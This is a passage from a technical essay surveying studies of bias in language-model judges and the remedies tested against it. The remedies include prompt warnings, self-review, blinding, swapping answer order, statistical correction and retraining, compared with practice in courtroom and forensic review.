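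Both wordings give the model judge a reason to doubt the record but don't forbid using it, much as a judge in court might tell jurors that a recording is inaudible. The instruction that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested forbids using the earlier score without suggesting that the score is wrong, which is closer to a ruling that police had no warrant for the recording. If model judges use such information because it usually helps, a reason for doubt should work better than a prohibition, and the results of the two studies fit that prediction. But the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and Shah and colleagues point out that their judges could also see evidence that contradicted the record. A fairer test would compare both kinds of instruction on the same items.

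The warning also made some judges flag more correct citations. Some older standards had been updated but not replaced by a newer one, so citing them was still correct. An accurate line in the record stopped judges from flagging most of these citations, but with the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude flagged them about as often as they did with no record. They seem to have stopped relying on the record even where it was right.

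### When judges ignore a reference answer

Judges sometimes fail to use information they are supposed to follow. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 judges mark answers by comparing them with a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. An answer that matched the new reference should have counted as correct. When the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book* and the new reference was "Bing Russell", one judge marked "Bing Russell" as incorrect because the enemy is really Shere Khan. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the reference.

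This was a failure to follow instructions, because the judge had to set aside its own knowledge and did not, though it may look like success at ignoring misleading information. Lee and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference. On the science questions, this reduced the accuracy loss from the swap from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Across four sets of questions, the stricter prompt removed 30% to 40% of the loss when the new reference was random. When the new reference was a plausible wrong answer, the loss was smaller to begin with, and the prompt removed 5% to 14% of it.

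GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same science questions with the ordinary prompt, so not all models have this problem. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the version that does not. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss to 66 points, because its reasoning brought up the facts it was supposed to ignore.

These results are compatible with those on earlier scores if a judge relies more on supplied information when it has no firm answer of its own. A model may know who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has no comparable knowledge of whether a summary deserves 3.8 or 4.2. Lee and colleagues found that the loss nearly vanished when the swapped reference matched what the judge already believed, and that it was small for questions about fast-changing facts. The code audits complicate this explanation because the models could have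 refuted the false assurances but often did not check them.

### Majority opinion

A line such as "most reviewers preferred answer A" is an earlier verdict attributed to many people. Whether a judge should ignore it depends on how the team will use the new verdict. A team that wants the most accurate verdict from one judge may want it to consider what others decided. But a team that is assembling a panel needs each judge to decide alone. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If the second and third judges copy the first, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

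An invented majority gives a judge no useful information. Yin and colleagues test warnings against seven biases, including majority opinion. The results on earlier scores suggest that a judge told to ignore the majority could still be influenced by it, especially when the majority favors an answer the judge is already likely to choose. Explaining why the majority is unreliable, for instance because the reviewers never saw the sources, might work better than only telling the judge to ignore it, but the experiments on scores and records do not test this.

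### Why answer order is different

A team can delete an earlier score from the prompt, but answer order comes from how the prompt is arranged. The judge has no particular sentence to ignore, and deleting either answer would leave nothing to compare.

Order also affects how a model processes the answers. A model can usually attend only to earlier text, so its representation of the second answer can depend on the first, but not the reverse. An instruction to ignore order doesn't change this. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites research in which models paid more attention to earlier positions and made the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long text.

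Correcting for order requires information about which position the judge favors, and this varies between models and prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, though the second result is within the range of chance. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found the opposite tendency in tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. In the pooled results for eight models, the judges picked "Response B" about 61% of the time.

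Some practical guides still recommend an instruction to ignore answer order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests telling the judge that its evaluation "should not be influenced by the order" of the responses, along with other remedies, such as judging each pair in both orders.

Padolsey tested a prompt that told the judge to "avoid any position biases". When the options were labeled (A) and (B), the instruction raised the share of verdicts for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The same kind of instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced without the instruction, judges picked option A only 26.6% of the time with it. The tests covered about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. The essay doesn't include the full prompt, the number of trials, margins of error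 or separate results for each model.

This is weak evidence of a systematic backfire. Padolsey also reports that small changes unrelated to bias, such as replacing "Response A" with "(A)", can shift the preference by 5 to 10 points or more. The increase of just over 5 points is within that range, so sensitivity to wording explains the results at least as well as a backfire does. If mentioning position bias reliably made it worse, the increase should also appear with other labels. Adding an equally long neutral sentence to some prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

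Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, ran a more informative test, though it varied the order of scores in a rubric, not the order of answers. Six open models scored single texts by choosing among descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5. The researchers rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. A warning against favoring the first option would suit GPT-OSS-20B but could make Gemma-3-27B more biased.

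Xu and colleagues then compared several prompts by measuring how much a score's position changed its odds of being chosen. The table gives the average effect for six judges on two datasets, relative to the standard prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Position effect (standard prompt = 1) |
|---|---|
| Describe the scores in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
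| Show the judge its own earlier score and ask it to score again | 0.94 |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Add two worked examples, one for each end of the scale | 0.66 |

The instruction to ignore order removed about 1% of the bias. This figure is an average, so the instruction could have reduced bias in some judges and increased it in others, but it gives no reason to expect the instruction to help. The worked examples removed about a third of the bias, perhaps because they gave the judge a clearer idea of what each score means. Even so, position had a significant effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

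An instruction about the order of the scores would also not cover a related bias, which comes from the order of the criteria. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

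## Warning before the verdict and self-review after it

Jurors have usually heard a damaging remark before anyone can tell them to disregard it, but a team that runs a model judge can choose when to address bias. The team can describe a bias in the prompt before the judge reads the answers, or ask the judge to check its verdict for bias afterward. Yin and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*.

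### What the judges saw

The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each was tested for seven biases, with about 500 items per bias. Four of the test sets come from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Yin and colleagues built the other three, which cover authority, confidence and formatting.

| Bias | What makes the wrong answer attractive |
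|---|---|
| Length | The right answer to a math problem is a bare number, while the wrong one shows a paragraph of working |
| Majority opinion | A note says that 90% of people prefer the worse answer |
| Tone | The wrong options sound delighted and the right one sounds disappointed |
| Authority | The wrong answer cites invented research |
| Confidence | The wrong answer sounds certain and the right one hesitant |
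| Formatting | The wrong solution looks like a textbook page and the right one is plain text |
| Answer order | Nothing, because the judge sees each pair in both orders |

For the three new sets, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B embellished the wrong answers and made the right ones plainer or less certain. One question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." that supposedly documented that phones die.

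The standard prompt already instructs the judge to "avoid any potential bias", as well as to pick the correct answer without ties or explanations. The study therefore compares a specific warning with a general appeal to fairness, not with a prompt that doesn't mention bias.

The warning about authority also includes a reason and an instruction to disregard information. It defines the bias, states that "fake citations, unverifiable references, and academic jargon" do not make an answer more correct, and adds that a casual answer may still be right. It then tells the judge not to penalize an answer for lacking citations and, finally, to ignore style, tone and references.

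Self-review adds up to two more calls to the same model. A reviewer gets the question, the answers, the first verdict and a definition of the bias, and reasons step by step about whether the verdict was biased. Its prompt includes the instruction that "ambiguous cases should be classified as No." The judge then receives this analysis and gives a second verdict.

### Where each approach helped

Each cell gives the scores with the standard prompt, with the warning, and after self-review. The scores are percentages of right answers, except for answer order, where they show how often the judge reached the same verdict in both orders.

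| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
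| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Answer order | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

The warning raised 13 of the 21 scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged. It raised scores by 3.4 points on average, but about two thirds of that gain came from authority bias. On the other six biases, the average gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for self-review. Self-review raised every score except gpt-oss-120b's consistency across answer orders.

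The losses from the warning were small. All three judges did worse on formatting, by two to four items out of 500. The largest drop was 1.8 points, or about nine pairs, in Claude's consistency across answer orders. That could easily be noise, since three runs of nearly the same self-review procedure on Claude gave 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%.

If the drop is real, the warning's wording may have caused it. The warning tells the judge that it may favor the first answer and should reconsider whether the second is better, which would be bad advice for a judge that favors the second. Consistency scores don't show which position a judge favors. When Soumik gave five other judges pairs of identical answers, none favored either position by more than 4 points. Part of the change may also come from a difference in criteria between the published prompts. With the standard prompt, the judge decides which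 answer is correct, while with the warning about order, it decides how well each answer carries out the user's instruction.

Self-review has its clearest advantage over the warning on length bias. Gemma had plenty of room to improve, but the warning barely changed its accuracy, while self-review raised it by 15 points. Judging these items correctly requires solving a math problem, and the standard prompt forbids the judge to write anything except its choice. Self-review gives the judge space to do the calculation, so some of the gain may come from thinking longer rather than from thinking about bias.

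A further test on Claude suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues asked the reviewer to look for "any systematic bias" without naming a type. The reviewer also reasoned step by step, but accuracy on length rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. On tone and answer order, the unnamed version did as well as the named one. The researchers did not run the unnamed version on Gemma, where the gain was largest, and they did not test having the judge simply reconsider its answer with no mention of bias.

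### Why the reviewer let false citations pass

The ranking reverses for authority bias. Claude got 106 of the 500 items wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these errors (58.5%) and self-review corrected 28 (26.4%). The final scores imply that the warning also changed about three correct verdicts to wrong ones, while self-review changed none.

In a typical failure, Claude compared two answers to a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. One answer hesitantly said that vaccines and autism are not linked. The other said that Wakefield had documented such a link, and Claude chose it. The reviewer noted that the journal had retracted the paper, that the research was fraudulent and that it had confirmed nothing. But it concluded that the judge had probably picked this answer for addressing the question more directly, and reported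 no bias.

Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to timing: the warning leads the judge to discount the citation before it settles on an answer, whereas the reviewer has to decide afterwards why the judge ruled as it did. That is plausible, but the prompts also differ in other ways. The warned judge has to decide which answer is true, while the reviewer has to decide whether bias caused the verdict, and a false verdict can always have some other cause. The reviewer must also answer "No" when the evidence is ambiguous, and the judge gave no reasons for it to examine. Reasons might not have helped much, since the judges in *The Silent Judge* did not mention the labels that had influenced them.

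Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by showing the judge its first verdict with the exact text of the warning and asking it to choose again. Yin and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that a model defends its own decisions. Telling the reviewer that the verdict came from a different model changed the results by at most 0.8 points.

A judge can also state the correct conclusion and still give the wrong first verdict. Brown and colleagues examined cases where a false note from a supposed expert turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In 67% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then followed the note anyway. Both models were more likely to follow the note after a longer investigation, though hard cases could cause both the long investigation and the error. Asking a judge to check more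 carefully might not prevent these errors, since it had already checked and found the correct answer.

### Whether the judges only learned to distrust the cue

Except in the test of answer order, the cue in Yin and colleagues' items always favors the wrong answer, so the scores cannot show whether a judge has overcorrected and now rejects the answer the cue favors even when it is right.

This worry is more than theoretical because the warnings protect only some kinds of answers. They forbid the judge to penalize an answer for being short, lacking citations, sounding unsure or looking messy, but not for being long, well sourced, confident or tidy. In the test, the protected answer is always the correct one.

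The prompts also forbid ties. Zhao and colleagues found that stricter instructions about citations made judges call ties between answers of different quality, and a forced choice hides that problem completely. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, light mitigations reduced the harm from false notes but also led judges to discard notes that would have corrected a mistake.

Published studies sometimes count a possible overcorrection as a success. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared simulated job interviews under the instruction "Do not consider conversation length as a factor", and both slightly preferred shorter interviews. The paper concludes that the instruction effectively counters a natural preference for long texts. But it reports no comparison without the instruction, so the judges may have overcorrected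 or may never have favored long interviews. They still favored interviews with longer individual turns, which the instruction did not mention.

### A detector trained to find bias

Yang and colleagues are more pessimistic about prompting than Yin and colleagues. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they argue that "surface-level instructions are insufficient to alter the model's underlying behavior", especially in weaker models. They propose a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, which reads a judge's verdict, writes an analysis and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If it finds bias, the judge sees the analysis and decides again.

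To train the detector, the researchers collected verdicts on each item with and without the misleading cue. They called a verdict biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger model then wrote an explanation for each verdict, and the researchers kept only the explanations that reached the known label. About 1,670 explanations were enough to train detectors of four sizes.

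They also ran the items without the cue, so their data show how much bias there was to remove. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B. For length, they told the model in a single sentence that length should not affect its judgment because longer responses are not necessarily better.

| Bias | No cue | Cue | Cue and instruction | Cue and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 93.0% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
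| Majority opinion | 65.8% | 65.6% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Tone | 94.9% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 90.0% |

The instruction removed about 4% of the length bias (using A in place of C) and none of the bias toward a cheerful tone. The false majority had almost no net effect on this judge, so there was little net bias to correct.

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do. Both use the same test sets for length, majority opinion and tone. On these, Yang and colleagues' instruction raised accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and Yin and colleagues' much longer warnings raised it by 1.5, both small gains. Yin and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion largely because only they tested authority, where the warning worked well.

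The choice of models explains more of the gap, particularly for self-review. Yang and colleagues write that judges have a limited capacity for self-reflection. They measured how well models spot biased verdicts, using a balanced test on which guessing would score 50%. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained scored 51.8% before training and 81.8% after. But DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 76.2% without that training. A small judge may well be unable to review itself, though the newer models in Yin and colleagues' study can to some extent.

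The detector must also do something besides remove the bias, because with the false majority in the prompt it brought Llama to 71.0%, which is better than Llama did when the prompt mentioned no majority. It may be solving the task for the judge. In one published example, the judge has to say how long ago a man's son was born, and the detector's "bias analysis" works out that the answer is 14 years. Telling GPT-4o only that its verdict was biased raised its accuracy on the length items from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the full analysis raised it to 91.2%.

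The gains shrink on other material. Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy on Yang and colleagues' own length-bias items by an average of 37 points. On two outside benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report average gains of 1 and 2 points for the same bias, though the largest detector gained 11 and 7. When Yin and colleagues attached the 8-billion-parameter version to three newer judges, it lowered five of the nine scores on biases it was not trained on. It also made all three judges less consistent across answer orders, even though the detector's training had covered answer order. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

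Yang and colleagues test whether their detector has merely learned to distrust the cue, which Yin and colleagues do not test. They built one set of items in which the longer answer is always right and another in which the majority is always right. A detector trained only on labels failed on most of these items and scored zero on the length set, because it had learned to treat the shorter answer as the right one. The detector trained on explanations still performed well. This test covers the detector's labels, not the judge's final verdicts, but the same items would be a good test of any warning in a prompt.

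A review helps only if the judge will change its verdict. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 more often kept a verdict after the detector had flagged it. When models kept a flagged verdict, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were wrong most often.

### Naming the bias or leaving it open

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a warning that names four biases with a general line that asks the judge to "self-reflect on your reasoning process and check whether you are biased". The general line sits in the prompt before the verdict, so it is not a second pass. The paper also tests five worked examples for each bias. The table gives the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, when the prompt contained a misleading majority or authority. The chemistry questions have ten options, and the preference pairs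 have two answers.

| Addition to the prompt | Majority, preference pairs | Majority, chemistry | Authority, preference pairs | Authority, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| Warning that names the biases | 66% | 48% | 66% | 53% |
| General line | 57% | 58% | 65% | 55% |
| Worked examples | 74% | 54% | 78% | 51% |

A warning that named the bias helped a good deal with majority opinion on the preference pairs but did not help on chemistry, where the general instruction worked better. For authority, the specific warning and the general instruction gave nearly equal results. For answer order, the specific warning suggested that the judge "shuffle the order mentally if needed". Neither this warning nor the general instruction changed average accuracy by more than 4 points.

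The worked examples look best on the preference pairs, but a model could learn from the published ones that experts and majorities are wrong. In one, a Harvard professor says that Na is the symbol for nitrogen, and in another, 90% of chemistry students choose the wrong formula for sulfuric acid. With the examples, Llama 3.3's accuracy on chemistry questions with a false majority rose from 43% to 81%. That gain is too large to be a correction of bias, because in another of the paper's tests the model got only 47% right with no misleading cue.

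So a team that knows which bias to expect has some reason to name it, but the evidence is mixed. The detector worked about as well when Yang and colleagues left the type of bias out of its prompt.

### Reasons, positive instructions and placement

Mock jurors tend to follow an instruction more closely when the judge's reason for it casts doubt on the evidence itself. Yin and colleagues' results on authority fit that pattern, since they warn the model judge that citations may be fake. They also warn that claims about majority opinion may be fabricated, and the gains there ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 points. But every warning combines its reason with a definition and an order, so the effect of each part is unknown.

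Brown and colleagues varied the wording of a misleading note and found that stating that an error was present influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than asking it to check for that error. Confident wording ("definitely") had more influence than tentative wording ("might"). A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. If corrections work the same way, "these references are invented" should work better than "ignore the references". This is a guess, because the experiment varied the misleading note and not the correction. A team can also use the first wording only when the references are in fact invented.

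Prompt writers can also tell a judge what to assess or what to ignore. Yin and colleagues' warnings do both. Their length warning ends by telling the judge to focus only on whether the final answer is correct, but it had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues provide the closest comparison. Their L2 prompt lists things to ignore and their L3 prompt tells the judge what to assess first, but both mention presentation. A clean test would compare a prompt containing only the positive instruction with one containing only the prohibition.

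The effect of a cue depends on where it appears. Brown and colleagues' false note had about twice as much effect in the system prompt or in a message at the end as in the middle of the record the judge was inspecting. It is unclear whether placement matters as much for warnings. Yin and colleagues put their warning before the answers, where it can affect how the model reads them. A warning after the answers comes too late for that but is closer to the verdict. Mock jurors did better when the trial judge reminded them at the end of the trial, and a team could easily try this by repeating its warning in the last line of the prompt.

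Any such test has to allow for the fact that rewording a prompt can change verdicts by itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts that both appealed to fairness, and they sometimes produced different majority verdicts. The first began "You are an impartial judge", while the second used the phrase "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The second generally made the judges less consistent from run to run, mostly on questions that were already close. A difference of a point or two between two warnings is therefore weak evidence that one works better than the other.

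## Removing the information or retraining the judge instead

However it is worded, an instruction to ignore a cue works only if the judge follows it, because the cue is still in the judge's input. A team can instead delete the cue before judging, correct the scores afterward, or retrain the judge so that the cue no longer affects its scores.

### Deleting names and labels

Blinding is the simplest of these methods. A program can easily delete a note that identifies an answer's author, and the note then can't influence the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, labeling a set of story requirements "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale.

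Removing labels may leave other clues to authorship, but a judge doesn't necessarily use them. Each of the ten models in that experiment had picked 20 requirements from a pool of 200, and a simple classifier matched 50.7% of the sets to the right model, compared with 10% by guessing. Yet judges that saw no labels did not favor their own sets after the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's choices and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied.

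Blinding does much less for written answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference, even though the blind prompt also told judges not to infer who had written what. When ranking eight answers, judges placed their own 1.24 places higher on average than the other judges did, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was almost three places. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the judges or their peers ranked those answers more accurately.

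### Style and opinions that identify the author

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide authorship by changing the text itself. Five judges compared answers to reading comprehension questions. The researchers focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these pairs, judges that recognized their own answer also tended to choose it (a correlation of 0.63).

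Judges had more trouble recognizing their own answers, and became more accurate, when two words in each answer were replaced with synonyms. A loss of quality is unlikely to explain the improvement, because people who compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals found them equally good, and the change had much less effect on judges that had written neither of the answers they were comparing.

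The researchers then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have removed the remaining clues, but recognition and self-preference both increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. That is plausible, but a clumsy paraphrase could also have made the competitor's answer less convincing.

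If they are right, part of what looks like self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that misread a passage when answering the question will probably misread it again when grading, and blinding can't prevent that without deleting the answer itself. A judge that makes different mistakes would help more. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* recommends panels of judges from several model families.

### Showing the context later

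Forensic examiners face a similar problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. But a confession has no bearing on whether two prints match, and if it influences the examiner, a jury that hears about both the confession and the match will count the confession twice.

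A laboratory can keep the confession from the examiner. But the examiner needs the suspect's fingerprint for the comparison, even though it may suggest what to look for in a smudged print from the crime scene. Under linear sequential unmasking, the examiner first analyzes the crime scene print alone, records a conclusion and a level of confidence, and only then sees the suspect's print. The procedure also limits how far the examiner may revise the first analysis. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved toward this approach partly because of circular reasoning in the case of Brandon Mayfield, whose fingerprint it had wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

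Knowing a colleague's verdict can influence a judgment as much as knowing about a confession. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* is a field study of firearms examiners who checked each other's work. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher in blind reviews, where the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion, than in ordinary reviews. For example, if ordinary reviewers disagreed in 5% of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21%. Much of the agreement in ordinary review may therefore come from seeing the first conclusion, though the result doesn't show which reviewers were more accurate.

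Some critics object that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modeled what happens when irrelevant context leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. Even a small drop in the evidence they require can considerably raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

Deciding which evidence should come first can also be hard. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, describe an expanded version of the procedure that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant evidence. They asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a fictional case of child abuse. Nineteen said they would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording and finally read the suspect's statement, while 16 would swap the first two steps. Some considered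 the recording the most objective evidence, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

A team can apply the same procedure to a model judge. It runs the judge without the earlier score, saves the verdict, and then reveals the score in a second call and asks whether the verdict should change. In self-review, the judge has already seen the cue when it gives its first verdict. The extra call costs money, but comparing the two verdicts shows how far the score moved the judge. The forensic evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for this remedy, because none of these studies measures how much staged disclosure improves accuracy.

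### Judging in both orders

A team can't hide which answer comes first, but it can run each comparison twice with the answers swapped.

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions, and each system gave the better answer to 50 of them. On 70 questions, 35 where X was better and 35 where Y was, the judge picks the better answer in either order. On the other 30, it always picks whichever answer comes first. With X first, X wins 35 + 30 = 65 comparisons. With Y first, X wins only 35. The average is 50, the number of questions X answered better, so the preference for the first answer has canceled out.

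The judge still can't tell which answer is better on 30 of the 100 questions. Treating conflicting verdicts as ties exposes these cases but doesn't resolve them. It can also understate a real difference between systems. If X were better on 60 questions, including 42 of the 70 that the judge gets right, its average would be (72 + 42) / 2 = 57 rather than 60.

A judge that picks the same answer in both orders can still be wrong. A judge that tossed a coin would pick the same answer twice on about half of the questions, and one that always prefers headings and bullet points would do so every time.

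Soumik tested the method on two benchmarks. The table shows how it changed each judge's agreement with the correct or human verdicts, in percentage points.

| Judge | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −6.5 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 |

The gains were small, and only the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash was significant before correction for multiple tests. The losses for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained significant after correction. A tie always counts as a mistake on LLMBar but is sometimes right on MT-Bench.

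These judges barely favored either position when the two answers were identical, but their verdicts on real pairs could still change with the order. Claude had ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. So a judge can be sensitive to order without having a constant preference that averaging could cancel. Running both orders doubles the number of calls, and a team that needs a winner also has to decide how to break ties, for example by sending them to a stronger judge or a person.

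### Correcting the scores afterward

If a team can measure a cue, it can estimate the cue's effect and subtract it. The best-known example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which Soumik cites as a correction for judges' preference for long answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline system. The correction fits a logistic regression to the verdicts:

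log odds of winning = system + *b* × tanh(length difference / *s*) + question

The first term measures the system's quality relative to the baseline, and the last accounts for how each system performs on harder or easier questions. In the middle term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences and *b* is the estimated effect of length. Tanh flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little. Because a system's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter, the regression can estimate *b* separately from the system's quality. The benchmark then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted chances of winning.

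Suppose *b* is 0.8, and on one question the system's answer is one standard deviation longer and has a 60% chance of winning. Length contributes 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 to the log odds. Removing that lowers the log odds from 0.41 to −0.20, which is a 45% chance of winning.

Dubois and colleagues found that this correction raised the benchmark's correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It needs no extra calls to the judge. But it adjusts a system's average, so it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong. It also removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including useful information that made the longer answers better.

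A regression like this corrects only for the cues the team thought to include, and only for effects of the form it assumes. Methods for reward models have had similar limits. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that the few earlier methods either addressed one type of bias or captured only simple linear correlations, and proposes a method for more complex biases.

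A newer approach uses disagreement between judges instead of a list of cues. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another's answers and calculated a rating for each model, using the Elo system from chess:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

Normally *K* is fixed and the result is either a win or a loss. In UDA, a small neural network sets *K* for each comparison and can give a result between a win and a loss, based partly on how closely each answer resembles what the judge would write. The researchers train the network without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

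Judges' ratings of their own answers differed from the other judges' average by −21% to +56% before the correction and by −15% to +4% afterward. The network is trained to produce closer agreement, so this change doesn't show that the ratings are better. The comparison with people is stronger evidence, with the average correlation with human rankings rising from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new questions. A team with ten judges should still check whether simply averaging their ratings does as well.

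The method works best when the judges' biases point in different directions. If one judge overrates a system by 10 points and another underrates it by 6, moving both scores halfway to their average leaves errors of +6 and −2, which cuts the total error, ignoring sign, from 16 points to 8. If the errors are +10 and +6, the same step leaves +9 and +7, and the total stays at 16. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias most judges share, such as a preference for long answers, would survive or grow stronger. The correction can also make an unusually accurate judge worse.

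### Training a judge to ignore a cue

A model may rely on majority opinion because doing so was rewarded during training. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to undo this with Epistemic Independence Training. They added a line such as "90% of people believe option X is better" to about 4,600 two-option exam questions. The line favored the right answer in half the questions and the wrong one in the other half, so following it was no better than guessing.

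The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| The majority is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |

On average, a model would earn 0.25 by always following the majority, 0.6 by always opposing it, and 1.25 by always being right. The rewards favor rejecting the majority's answer unless the model is at least 61% sure that answer is right. This imbalance may matter, since rewarding accuracy alone gave no improvement over the untrained model.

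The mix of training questions also matters. When the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B only on questions with a false majority, it learned to distrust the majority instead of ignoring it. It kept its original answer more often when the majority was wrong (84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%), but less often when the majority was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%).

Balanced training raised the same model's accuracy on new subjects from 70.1% to 83.3% when the prompt included a false majority. A model more than three times its size scored 75.2% without this training. With a false appeal to authority, which the smaller model had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.6%. However, training also raised its accuracy on questions without any cue from 77.0% to 84.4%, so the next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each misleading cue, compared with the same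 model and prompt without a cue.

| Model and cue | Untrained | Warning in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, false majority | 16.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, false authority | 13.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, false majority | 6.9 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, false authority | 3.9 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

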